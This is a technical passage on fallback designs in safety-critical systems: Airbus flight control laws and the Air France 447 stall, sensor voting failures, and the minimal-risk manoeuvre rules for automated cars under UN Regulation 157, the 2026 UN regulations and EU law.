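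The best-documented aircraft that use the technique are military. Besides using Auto GCAS, the US Air Force has let AI fly the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16. The Air Current reports that a system of "safety trips" monitors more than 200 limits during these flights. The Air Force first proved that system in the late 1990s, and kept it unchanged when it upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022 to run machine-learning models. The models therefore flew within limits that test pilots had relied on for more than two decades, in an aircraft whose behaviour engineers knew well.

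## Airbus flight control laws and the Air France 447 accident

Airbus airliners have used layered fallbacks since the late 1980s. In an Airbus A330, the pilots' sidesticks send electrical signals to computers, which work out how to move the control surfaces. If the computers lose data they need, they switch to simpler rules that leave more of the flying to the pilots. This happened on 1 June 2009 on Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. The most detailed account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, which reconstructed the flight from recorders that had spent 23 months on the seabed.

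### Normal, alternate and direct law

Much of the design concerns the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wings. Raising it increases lift up to a limit, beyond which the wings stall, producing less lift and much more drag. The aircraft then sinks even if its nose points up. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose.

Airbus uses the term "control law" for the rules that turn stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. The A330 has three main laws, one of which comes in several versions.

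| Law | Stick forward or back | Stick sideways | Remaining protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Sets the load factor | Sets the rate of roll | Pitch, bank, load factor, high speed, angle of attack |
| Alternate 1 | Sets the load factor | Sets the rate of roll | Load factor, sometimes reduced speed protections |
| Alternate 2 | Sets the load factor | Moves the surfaces directly | Load factor, sometimes reduced speed protections |
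| Direct | Moves the surfaces directly | Moves the surfaces directly | None |

The load factor is lift divided by weight, and it equals 1 in level flight. With the stick centred, normal and alternate law keep it close to 1 and trim the tail automatically, so the aircraft roughly holds its path without pilot input.

In normal law, a pilot can hold the stick all the way back and the aircraft will not stall, provided its sensors are working. Alternate and direct law replace this protection with a warning. A synthetic voice calls out "Stall, stall", followed by a chirping sound, and the pilot has to keep the aircraft from stalling. These fallback laws therefore offer a weaker guarantee than normal law, whereas the fallback in a Simplex system offers a stronger guarantee than the controller it replaces.

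### How the computers choose an airspeed

A pitot probe is a forward-facing tube that measures the pressure of the oncoming air. Computers compare this with the pressure of the surrounding air to calculate the aircraft's speed. The A330 has three probes and calculates a separate speed from each. The flight control computers combine the speeds as follows:

1. They normally use the median, which is the middle value.
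2. If one speed differs too much from the other two, they reject it and use the average of the remaining two.
3. If those two then differ too much from each other, they reject both and switch to alternate law 2.
4. They also switch to alternate law 2 if the speed they are using falls by more than 30 knots (kt) in one second.

Suppose the three speeds are 270, 272 and 275 kt, and ice makes the first drop to 97 kt. The median is still 272 kt. Once the computers have rejected the faulty value, they use the average of the other two, 273.5 kt.

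If ice blocks two probes to a similar degree, the measured speeds might be 97, 100 and 275 kt. The median is 100 kt, but only the 275 kt reading is correct. The last rule helps here because losing 30 kt in one second would require a deceleration of 1.6 g. That is implausible for an airliner in flight, so the probes are much more likely to be at fault.

A wrong airspeed also corrupts other measurements. The BEA gives the example of an A330 flying at 35,000 ft and Mach 0.8 (80 percent of the speed of sound) into a 30 kt headwind. If ice reduced the indicated Mach number to 0.3, the instruments would show an airspeed of 97 kt instead of 272 kt and an outside temperature of −31 °C instead of −54 °C. The calculated wind would be a 249 kt tailwind, and the altitude would read about 300 ft too low.

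### XL Airways flight 888T: two sensors that agreed

The same kind of voting can fail without any sudden jump. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 of XL Airways Germany crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, during a demonstration of its low-speed protection, killing all seven people on board. Staff had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier without covering its angle-of-attack sensors. Water inside two of the three sensors froze during the flight, and both stuck at nearly the same angle.

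If the two frozen sensors read 4 degrees while the true angle rises to 15, the median of 4, 4 and 15 is 4, so the computers calculate that the aircraft is far from a stall and reject the working sensor. The pilots had slowed down at low altitude to demonstrate the protection, which, according to the BEA, could not activate because the sensors were blocked.

The stall warning still sounded, which showed that at least one angle-of-attack sensor was working. On the A330, the warning uses the highest valid angle of attack instead of a vote among the sensors. Two sensors stuck at a low value therefore cannot suppress it, but a single sensor reading too high can cause a false warning.

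Voting, like requiring two monitors to agree, protects only against independent faults. Rinsing an aircraft or flying through a cloud of ice crystals can affect all its sensors at once.

### From the blocked probes to the stall

The captain of flight 447 had left to rest eight minutes before the failure. One co-pilot was flying and the other was monitoring. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 ft through the top of a slightly turbulent cloud layer, where ice crystals probably entered the pitot probes faster than the heaters could melt them. Such blockages usually clear by themselves within a minute or two.

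At 2 h 10 min 05 UTC, a drop in one of the measured speeds, lasting less than a second, disconnected the autopilot and triggered alternate law 2B, which has no protection against high or low speed. The aircraft remained in this law for the rest of the flight, even after the measured speeds recovered. The automatic thrust control disconnected a few seconds after the autopilot, leaving the engine fans at 84 percent of their reference speed, although level flight needed 95 percent.

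A gust rolled the aircraft about 8 degrees to the right. The flying pilot took over and moved the stick from side to side, almost to its limits, while pulling it back. Within ten seconds the nose was 11 degrees above the horizon.

At 2 h 10 min 16, the monitoring pilot said, "we've lost the speeds". He then noticed that the aircraft was climbing and told his colleague several times to descend. The flying pilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. According to BEA's *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011), the rate of climb fell from 7,000 to 700 ft per minute.

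By 2 h 10 min 49, the angle of attack was slightly less than 5 degrees, the pilot had the roll under control and the left-hand speed display was correct again. The aircraft had not stalled, but it had lost much of its speed in the climb. An aircraft with a true airspeed of 461 kt would slow to about 380 kt if it gained 3,000 ft purely by trading speed for height.

At 2 h 10 min 51 the stall warning began. The aircraft had climbed to about 37,500 ft by then, and soon afterwards it started to shake, a sign of an approaching stall. The flying pilot selected full thrust but kept commanding the nose up. As the angle of attack increased, drag rose so much that the engines could not accelerate the aircraft. The automatic trim moved the horizontal stabilizer from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute, where it stayed until the end of the flight.

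About 15 seconds after the warning began, all three displayed speeds read 185 kt. The sensor fault that had started the emergency was over, but the aircraft was entering a deep stall. It peaked at about 38,000 ft and then began to fall.

### The stall warning that fell silent

The captain returned at 2 h 11 min 42. By then the aircraft was falling through about 35,000 ft at 10,000 ft per minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. Within seconds, the measured speeds became invalid and the stall warning stopped after sounding continuously for 54 seconds.

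The stall warning depends on sensors that need enough airflow to measure the angle of attack. To prevent false warnings, the computers treat these sensors' readings as invalid when all three measured speeds are below 60 kt. This makes sense when a low measured speed means that the aircraft is moving slowly, but at such a steep angle, air no longer enters the pitot probes properly, so the measured speed can be far below the real one. On Flight 447, the stall became so severe that the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings that indicated it.

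As a result, the warning returned when the pilot correctly lowered the nose, because the angle of attack decreased and the speeds became valid. It stopped when he raised the nose, which was the wrong action. The warning started again ten times after 2 h 11 min 45, and on at least two occasions the pilot flying responded with a nose-up command.

Faulty airspeed had probably cut the stall warning short earlier as well. The A330 sounds the warning at a smaller angle of attack at high Mach numbers, because the margin before a stall is smaller. Just after the autopilot disconnected, the warning sounded twice, for a little over a second in all, and the monitoring pilot asked, "What is that?" It should have lasted longer, but with all three probes blocked, the computers calculated a low Mach number and raised the threshold to about 10 degrees.

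When the recording ended at 2 h 14 min 28, the nose was 16 degrees above the horizon, but the aircraft was falling at 10,912 ft per minute (108 kt) while moving forwards at 107 kt. Its path therefore sloped down at about 45 degrees, which in still air would mean an angle of attack of about 61 degrees. The pilots' displays showed the nose's angle to the horizon, but not the angle of attack.

### What else depended on airspeed

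A dependency table for this fallback would have listed airspeed in many rows. For example, the computers normally use airspeed to adjust how strongly the aircraft responds to the stick, because a control surface produces more force in faster air. In alternate law 2B they have no reliable speed, so they fix some settings at the values for 330 kt. At 185 kt, the same surface movement produces only about a third as much force as at 330 kt. The BEA found that the fixed settings usually make little difference but can make the aircraft respond unusually at very low speed.

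The pilot also lost a cue. When a conventional aircraft slows towards a stall, the pilot has to pull back harder to keep the nose up. In this version of alternate law, the computers make that correction, so with too little thrust the aircraft can eventually stall even if nobody touches the stick.

The flight directors, bars on each pilot's main display that show which way to steer, need data from at least two speed computers. When the speeds disagreed, the bars disappeared, but the flight directors stayed switched on, so the bars came back whenever two speeds agreed again. The autopilot and automatic thrust would have stayed off until a pilot re-engaged them.

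When the flight director bars returned at 2 h 10 min 26, their target had changed from the cruising altitude to a climb of 6,000 ft per minute, close to the aircraft's actual rate of climb. The target later changed to a climb of 1,400 ft per minute, so the bars still indicated a climb when the stall warning sounded. The BEA considers it likely that the flying pilot tried to follow them, and notes that their reappearance could have made them seem trustworthy.

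The speed display could also mislead the pilots as it recovered. An arrow on it predicts the speed ten seconds ahead from recent changes. When the measured speed on the right jumped back to its true value, the jump registered as acceleration, so the arrow may have indicated that the aircraft was gaining speed around the time of the stall warning. The flying pilot later said he had the impression they were going fast, and reduced the engines to idle.

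Even the backup instrument was not independent, because it shared a probe with the third speed computer. The monitoring pilot switched the right-hand display to that computer to give his colleague a better reading. But that computer's probe was still blocked, while the probe he had switched away from was about to recover, so the switch prolonged the error.

The flight control computers had detected a pattern typical of blocked probes, but the messages on the pilots' screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change to alternate law. The screen also showed a maximum speed without a minimum, which could lead pilots to think that flying too fast was the main danger.

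### A procedure that needed no airspeed

The pilots had a fallback that would have worked without the probes. If an aircraft of known weight holds a suitable pitch angle and thrust, it will settle at a safe speed even if nobody can measure that speed. Airbus's unreliable airspeed procedure uses this fact. Pilots switch off the automatic systems and set pitch and thrust from memory, then look up more precise values in a table. At cruising altitude, the initial pitch angle is 5 degrees.

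The pitch reading comes from inertial sensors, which measure rotation and acceleration and do not use the pitot probes. Like the fallback plan in Fallback-Safe MPC, the procedure therefore relies on measurements that remain available after the failure. The important difference is that Fallback-Safe MPC starts its plan automatically when an alarm sounds, while the A330's pilots had to recognise the failure, remember that a procedure existed and decide that it applied.

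In its manual, Air France told pilots to take the immediate actions only if the failure "dangerously affected" the flight. Pilots generally associated this with a risk of hitting the ground, and they practised the procedure at low altitude. Their simulator exercise also produced no error messages, whereas there were many on flight 447. Both pilots said they had lost reliable speed readings, but neither called for the procedure.

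### What happened on similar flights

The BEA examined flight data from 13 other cases in which A330s or closely related A340s lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. The autopilot disconnected every time, and in 12 cases the aircraft stayed in alternate law until the end of the flight. The longest continuous loss of valid readings lasted 3 minutes 20 seconds. None of these aircraft left its safe flight range, and altitude usually varied by no more than about 1,000 ft. Five crews deliberately descended after a stall warning, one by 3,500 ft.

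None of the 13 cases showed any sign that the crew had carried out the unreliable airspeed procedure. Four crews did not recognise the failure as unreliable airspeed. Seven re-engaged the autopilot during the event, two of them while the two speeds that agreed were both wrong. The stall warning sounded in nine cases.

The investigators also compared reports and statements from crews involved in 17 similar events, two of which were among the 13. These pilots generally found the situation hard to analyse and rarely used the procedure. Some faced so many warnings that they could not decide which procedure to choose. Others were certain the speeds were wrong, so they did not regard them as "unreliable" and thought the procedure did not apply. Some concentrated on pitch and thrust first. The pilots noticed the stall warning, but many thought it was inconsistent with the situation.

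A 2003 incident on an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM more closely resembled flight 447. Both pilots pulled back when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go. They then pushed strongly forwards in response to repeated stall warnings. The load factor swung between 1.96 and −0.26 g, at times pulling the occupants out of their seats. But altitude varied by less than 600 ft, and the aircraft survived.

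The investigators did not include the TAM flight in the 13 because they had no crew report. Other known events also lacked enough data, so the 13 are not a random sample. Even a random sample of 13 would not prove that crews could be relied on to cope. If crews lost control in one such event in five, 13 events would pass without a loss about 5 percent of the time.

### Pilot error or an unreasonable handover

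The case against the pilots is that they lost control of an aircraft they could have flown. The engines and control surfaces responded correctly throughout. Investigators simulated the first 49 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and found that, without any input from the flying pilot, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left but changed little in pitch or altitude. The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and the right-hand one for at most 61. The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds without either pilot mentioning it.

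The opposing view is that the design expected too much of pilots who had been monitoring a quiet night flight. They suddenly had to fly manually near the aircraft's maximum altitude, with unfamiliar roll control, while diagnosing a fault that no message identified. Neither pilot had trained for manual flying or unreliable airspeed at high altitude. The monitoring pilot could not easily see what his colleague was doing, because moving one sidestick does not move the other. The captain had also left the less experienced co-pilot in charge without explicitly assigning roles in front of both men.

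The BEA finds the pilot's initial nose-up command fairly easy to explain by surprise, turbulence and a false drop in the displayed altitude. It finds his persistence harder to understand. It suggests several reasons, including concentration on the roll, an earlier wish to climb above the clouds and mental overload, but the recordings cannot show which was responsible.

Both accounts can be correct. The simulation is strong evidence that the pilot's commands put the aircraft into the stall, and the records of other flights are strong evidence that the aircraft's designers should not have relied on crews to recognise the failure and use the procedure. Many other pilots had also doubted genuine stall warnings, which is consistent with wider research on distrust of alarms.

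Between February 2005 and March 2009, Airbus learned of 16 incidents in which at least two Pitot probes may have become blocked, nine of them in 2008. It classified the failure as "major", the second-lowest of four levels, because crews had a procedure and training for it. EASA agreed in March 2009 and did not require airlines to replace the probes. The BEA concluded that the assumptions about crew behaviour behind this classification did not hold in the accident.

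The probes met standards stricter than the legal minimum. But the legal tests covered supercooled water only up to 30,000 ft, and all 13 of the other incidents took place above that height. No wind tunnel could reproduce all the conditions found in such clouds. Air France had begun installing a newer type of probe and finished refitting the first aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the accident.

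### The criminal case

French courts have reached opposite conclusions about the companies' responsibility. In 2023, a lower court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, finding that both had made mistakes but that nobody could prove the mistakes had caused the crash.

On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus and fined each €225,000, the maximum for corporate manslaughter. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), the court held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes in which the pilots' actions occurred. In her view, the companies could have prevented the accident if they had fully understood how serious the probe failures were.

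Airbus (2026) announced the same day that it would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, which reviews questions of law. It pointed out that the ruling contradicted the 2023 acquittal and the investigating judges' 2019 decision to dismiss the case. Air France had not reacted when AFP reported the verdict. Both companies have consistently denied criminal liability and blamed pilot error.

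The investigators took no position on guilt, since their role is to improve safety, not assign blame. The court's wording goes further than their report, which lists the pilots' actions among the events that led to the accident and attributes them partly to training and design.

### New training, stall warnings and backup speeds

Air France finished replacing the old probes on its A330s and A340s on 11 June 2009, ten days after the accident. In August, following an order from EASA, it fitted probes from another manufacturer in two of the three positions. By February 2010 it had fitted them in the third. The new probes may resist ice better, but the aircraft again had three probes from one manufacturer, which gives less protection against a shared design weakness than a mix does.

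The airline also added a simulator session in summer 2009 in which pilots practised flying at high altitude in alternate law, responding to a stall warning, and landing without airspeed readings. The BEA recommended making high-altitude stall exercises compulsory and using surprise in training, because pilots who know which failure is coming do not have to diagnose it. Since March 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots to recover from full stalls and to fly manually without reliable airspeed, a rule prompted mainly by another stall accident in 2009. European rules now require similar training.

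Stall procedures have changed too. At the time of the accident, pilots learned to reduce the angle of attack and apply full thrust together, and to expect little loss of altitude. In 2010, Airbus and other manufacturers adopted a procedure in which pilots lower the nose first. Flight 447 illustrates why the order matters, since full thrust did not help while the nose remained high.

The investigators asked EASA to review the rule that disabled the stall warning at very low measured speeds. Removing the rule could bring back the false warnings it was meant to prevent. An alternative is to keep the warning on, once it has started in flight, until valid data show that the stall is over. The investigators also recommended adding a visual stall indication to accompany the sound, reviewing how flight directors reappear, and studying whether to show pilots the angle of attack. They wanted regulators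 to consider a message identifying the fault when computers detect blocked probes.

Since 2015, European certification standards for external probes have included ice-crystal conditions as well as the supercooled water that the older tests covered.

Backup speed displays avoid the probes by calculating speed from the angle of attack. In level flight, lift must equal weight, so

mg = K Pₛ C_L M²,

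where m is the aircraft's mass, g is gravity, K is a constant for the aircraft, Pₛ is the pressure of the surrounding air and M is the Mach number. C_L, the lift coefficient, depends mainly on the angle of attack. If the computers know the other quantities, they can calculate M without a pitot probe.

Airbus's Back-Up Speed Scale uses this relationship to show whether the aircraft is flying too fast, too slowly or within a safe range. On aircraft that have it, the scale appears when the pilots switch off all three speed computers. Airbus recommends using it only below 25,000 ft. The BEA's figures help to explain this limit. A change of 1 degree in the angle of attack corresponds to about 5 kt during take-off or approach but 25 kt in cruise, so a small sensor error matters much more at high altitude. Some newer aircraft, including the Boeing 787, can display a numerical backup speed calculated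 from the angle of attack.

These displays would help with blocked pitot probes, but they need working angle-of-attack sensors. On XL Airways flight 888T, the two frozen sensors could have produced a backup speed that was steady and plausible but wrong. On flight 447, the 60 kt rule would have discarded the angle-of-attack readings during the stall, so a backup display would have needed a different way to check them.

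## Minimal-risk manoeuvres and the rules for automated driving

The rules for automated driving rely on a car's ability to stop. If the automated system can no longer drive and nobody takes over, the car brings itself to a standstill. An airliner cannot stop in mid-air, so when its computers lose their airspeed readings, they leave more of the flying to the pilots.

A minimal-risk manoeuvre is the driving a car does to reach a minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines this condition as stable and stopped. It lists reasons for ending a trip this way: a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the automated system, a driver who does not respond to a request to take over, or departure from the operational design domain. This domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the manufacturer designed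 the system. It is in effect a list of assumptions, so a car that has left its domain is in much the same position as one whose monitor has raised an invalidation alarm.

The word "minimal" is ambiguous, as a commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) points out. It could mean the lowest risk that this car can still reach, or the lowest risk that people should expect a car to reach. For a car that has lost its steering in a tunnel, the two are very different. The commentary's author had earlier proposed a hierarchy of conditions to clarify the definition.

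Some failures leave the automated system unable to carry out any manoeuvre. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an industry paper by the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, gives the examples of a system losing its backup power after its main power, or losing its computing capability. The car then needs a separate "failure mitigation strategy", such as having its ordinary brake electronics stop it in its path.

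### Systems that may call on a driver

The newest UN rules distinguish two kinds of automated driving feature. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a supplier's guide to the rules, explains that an ADSF-1 feature needs a fallback user, who must resume driving on request, while an ADSF-2 feature does not. A motorway system that lets the driver watch a film is ADSF-1, while a driverless taxi is ADSF-2 even with passengers on board, because none of them has agreed to drive.

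The minimal-risk manoeuvre is a second fallback for an ADSF-1 feature, used when the fallback user fails to take over, and usually the only fallback for an ADSF-2 feature. An ADSF-2 feature must therefore be able to stop safely after every failure its designers consider plausible. An ADSF-1 feature needs the same ability, because its fallback user may have fallen asleep.

### The sequence in UN Regulation 157

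UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads while the driver does something else. It originally allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. When the system can no longer continue, the following happens:

1. The system asks the driver to take over and keeps driving in the meantime. It may slow down, but it should not stop unless the situation requires it.
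2. If the driver does not respond, the warning intensifies after 4 s at the latest and includes a signal that the driver can feel, such as vibration.
3. If there is still no response, the car begins the minimal-risk manoeuvre, no earlier than 10 s after the request started. It turns on its hazard lights at the same moment.
4. The car slows down in its lane, aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s², until it has stopped or the driver takes over.

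If the car holds its speed while it waits, it covers these distances:

| Stage | From 60 km/h | From 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the driver | 167 m in 10 s | 361 m in 10 s |
| Braking at 4 m/s² | 35 m in 4.2 s | 163 m in 9.0 s |
| Total | 201 m in 14.2 s | 524 m in 19.0 s |

When the system can foresee an event, such as the end of the motorway, it has to make the request early enough for the car to stop in time if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, that means at least 524 m before the event. Like Fallback-Safe MPC, the rule requires the car to always keep enough room for its fallback, at least for foreseeable events.

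The limit of 4 m/s² gives the traffic behind more time to react and leaves some braking capacity in reserve. The example car's brakes should deliver 6 m/s², so the manoeuvre would still work as planned if worn tyres reduced this to 5 m/s². On a road with grip for only 2 m/s², the braking distance from 60 km/h would double to 69 m.

The system can brake harder to avoid an imminent collision. It can also start the manoeuvre immediately and brake at more than 4 m/s² if the car or the automated system has failed severely.

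### How long drivers take

Whether 10 s is long enough depends on the driver. In the 2017 paper *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control at 70 mph when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 s. The median was about 4.5 s for drivers with nothing else to do and about 6 s for drivers who had been reading.

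Takeover times are shorter in most experiments, largely because the driver faces an urgent hazard. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, found a mean of 2.7 s, with means in individual experiments ranging from 0.7 to 19.8 s. Drivers were slower when they held a phone or tablet, and faster when they had practised a takeover earlier in the same experiment. Real drivers may go months without a takeover request, so averages from practised participants probably understate how long real drivers would take.

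Ten seconds is therefore enough for a typical driver who is awake, but not for everyone. A driver who needs 25.7 s will find the car already stopped, since even from 130 km/h it stops after 19 s. The rule does not require every driver to respond in time, because the car can stop without the driver.

Even a driver who is holding the wheel may not be driving well yet. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 s to steer steadily again after the automation handed over. A car that ends its manoeuvre as soon as the driver touches the controls may be replacing a working fallback with a weaker one.

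Several governments want the new UN rules to deal with this more explicitly. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises proposals from September and October 2026 by Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council. Under these proposals, the system would hand over gradually and could take back control if the car responded unsafely. It would treat people as ready to take over only if they were in a position to operate the controls and had shown an appropriate response. If there was too little time for a safe handover, it would stop the car.

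The system needs separate sensors to check whether a person is ready to take over. The draft UN rules required it to assess whether the fallback user was "awake" and "correctly seated". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the US, supported the principle but found both terms too vague. It added that driver-monitoring systems work less well in some lighting and with some eyewear. Low sun could therefore affect the road camera and the cabin camera at once.

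### Where to stop

The international standard ISO 23793-1 (2024) classifies minimal-risk manoeuvres by where the car ends up. In a traffic-lane stop it stays on the carriageway, and in a road-shoulder stop it pulls over. Its detailed requirements cover two versions of the traffic-lane stop. In a straight stop the car brakes without following the lane, and in an in-lane stop it also steers to stay between the markings. The standard also gives principles for choosing a type based on the state of the car and the surrounding traffic, and for changing type during the manoeuvre.

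A car may also be able to drive on to somewhere safer. A proposal for the guidance that accompanies the new UN rules, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, gives the examples of leaving the motorway or going to the nearest parking space. Each kind of stop needs different information:

| Stop | What the car has to know |
|---|---|
| Straight stop | Its own speed, and preferably what is ahead |
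| In-lane stop | Also where the lane runs, from its markings or from a map and an accurate position |
| Road-shoulder stop | Also whether there is a shoulder, whether it is clear, and what is beside and behind the car |
| Motorway exit or parking space | Nearly everything it needs for normal driving, including a correct map |

The safest places to stop are therefore the hardest to reach for a car that has lost some of its perception. The straight stop needs the least information, but it works only on a fairly straight road. Suppose the example car brakes from 20 m/s at 4 m/s² on a bend with a radius of 500 m. It travels 50 m before it stops. If it goes straight, it ends up 50²/(2 × 500) = 2.5 m to one side of the lane's centre. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m to spare on each side, so it crosses the line after about 28 m.

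A car can prepare for camera failure by storing the shape of the road ahead while its sensors still work. If the camera then fails, the car can follow the stored path for the few seconds that braking takes, using wheel and rotation sensors to estimate its position. This lets it stop approximately in its lane instead of braking in a straight line, but it will not detect anything that has moved into its path since the camera failed.

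Stopping in a traffic lane is itself dangerous, because other vehicles may hit the stationary car. A designer choosing between the lane and the shoulder has to weigh that danger against the chance that a car with impaired sensing will hit something as it pulls over.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless cars, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). There are two texts with largely the same technical content, because the countries involved belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale and recognises other members' approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where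 manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Regulation 157 prescribes a sequence with times and limits. The new rules instead rely mainly on a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues from evidence that its system poses no unreasonable risk. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary of the draft by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements. The draft contains general duties instead, such as that the system's driving must not cause a collision.

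The fallback rules likewise state when the car must reach a safe stopped state, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. An ADSF-1 feature must reach one if the fallback user is unavailable or does not respond. According to *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), by the engineering association SAE, ADSF-1 and ADSF-2 features must also aim to stop in a safe location, in compliance with traffic rules, after leaving their operational design domain. SAE wrote this to correct a draft explanation which suggested that ADSF-2 features could meet a lower standard. The experts preparing the guidance recommended leaving out another passage on how the two kinds of feature might differ, because they had not fully explored the question.

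The rules call the stopped state a "mitigated risk condition" rather than a minimal one. Drafters changed the wording late in the process. UNECE's *ADS*, a proposal to amend the global text, replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one of its tables. The new term is more accurate, since a car that stops in a traffic lane has reduced its risk but hardly minimised it. It also sets a lower standard for the manufacturer. The proposed guidance expects the car to be fully stopped with its parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights, and accepts a stop in the lane as a possible end state.

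The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months, the regulation will enter into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that entry into force would take roughly one month.

A global technical regulation does not bind anyone directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each treaty member starts its own process to adopt all or part of the text, and gives written notice if it decides it cannot. Sidley expects that the United States "almost certainly will not" turn the UN text into US regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and taking comments until 31 July 2027.

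### Reporting a stop in an unsafe place

Manufacturers must monitor their cars after sale and report what goes wrong. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, describes three tiers of reporting in the draft: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and periodic reports on broader trends. Reportable occurrences include a failure to achieve a mitigated risk condition "when necessary".

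SAE's *ADS* (2026), dated 26 April, describes a gap in this wording. The text requires a report if the car fails to reach the stopped state, but not if it stops in an unsafe place or if conflicts with other road users occur on the way. A car that stops just beyond the crest of a hill has therefore achieved its mitigated risk condition. SAE argued from this that the guidance should not demand reports that the regulation does not require, and noted that the regulation never defines an unsafe stopping place. It did not ask the drafters to close the gap.

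The final text does not appear to have changed on this point. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, which summarises the last changes before the vote, mentions the fallback requirements and the data-recording specifications but not the reporting item. In July, a revised proposal for the guidance removed the provisions on the chosen stopping place, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The proposal added a different example of failure, in which the car does not reach a safe state in the way the manufacturer's safety case describes. The experts agreed to return later to cases where the stopping place may have contributed to a collision before the car moved off again.

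SAE's argument is legally sound, because a manufacturer can't reliably report something that nobody has defined. But if a car stops in a dangerous place and nobody hits it, regulators may not hear about it unless the event falls under another reporting item. They would then learn how often cars stop in dangerous places mainly from collisions. A simpler duty to report every minimal-risk stop, with its location, would avoid the problem of definition because regulators could judge which places were dangerous.

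Consumer Reports asked for something close to this in the United States. It wants reports to include whether the system asked a person to intervene, whether it initiated a minimal risk condition and whether it was outside its operational design domain. It also wants the number of miles driven, which is needed to turn a count of events into a rate. But the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, argued that some of the draft's thresholds would produce many reports of little value, for example when a car needs towing because of slight damage to a sensor.

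A second phase of drafting could still change the rules. In September 2026 the United Kingdom submitted open questions about the definition of the mitigated risk condition and about what should happen and be reported afterwards. Canada proposed requiring the system to select a suitable condition as well as try to reach it. The new working group is due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026 and to deliver its proposals by January 2029.

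### The EU rules

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the European Union's own rules for fully automated vehicles. It gives more specific requirements for the stop than the new UN rules do. The car should slow down at no more than 4 m/s², as in Regulation 157, though it may brake harder after a severe failure. It should stop in the safest place that the traffic and the road allow.

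Manufacturers have been able to register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year under these rules. European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which took effect on 24 March 2026, prepares for lifting this limit, starting with automated valet parking. In this application a car drives itself between a drop-off point and a parking space at no more than 30 km/h. The amendment adds three provisions about the minimal risk condition:

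- The car must go directly to this condition if it recognises misuse or damage to itself.
- It need not do so if it only appears to have left its permitted area, for instance because of a temporary error in its position, and then confirms that it is still inside.
- It may leave the condition if a person switches it to manual mode and drives it.

The provision about position errors is one of the few rules written to prevent false fallbacks. The concrete and metal in a garage can easily disturb a car's positioning, and a car that stopped for every brief error could block a ramp.

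### When perception or the map is what failed

None of these rules ignores failures of perception, but they differ in how much working perception they assume the car still has.

Regulation 157 does not classify the failure of a single sensor as severe unless something else also affects the system's safety. The car should therefore give the driver the full 10 s to take over, during which it travels 361 m at 130 km/h using its remaining sensors. This is reasonable if those sensors are adequate on their own. If the lane markings are no longer visible, the car has to follow an appropriate path based on the traffic and the road, so its sensors must still be able to detect both. After a severe failure, the regulation allows for the system no longer meeting the requirements, and requires it only to aim for a safe handover. A driver who has been watching a film may then have to take over from a car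 that can no longer detect its surroundings.

An error in the map can defeat the rule about foreseeable events even when every other part of the system works correctly. If the map places the end of the motorway 300 m too far ahead, a car at 130 km/h makes its request 224 m before the real end instead of 524 m. It passes the end while still waiting for the driver, and stops 300 m beyond it.

ISO 23793-1 provides best for a car that can no longer perceive most of its surroundings, because the straight stop needs so little information. But the standard does not cover how the car detects that it needs to stop. If the perception software interprets a scene wrongly but with high confidence, and no monitor detects the error, the car never begins the manoeuvre.

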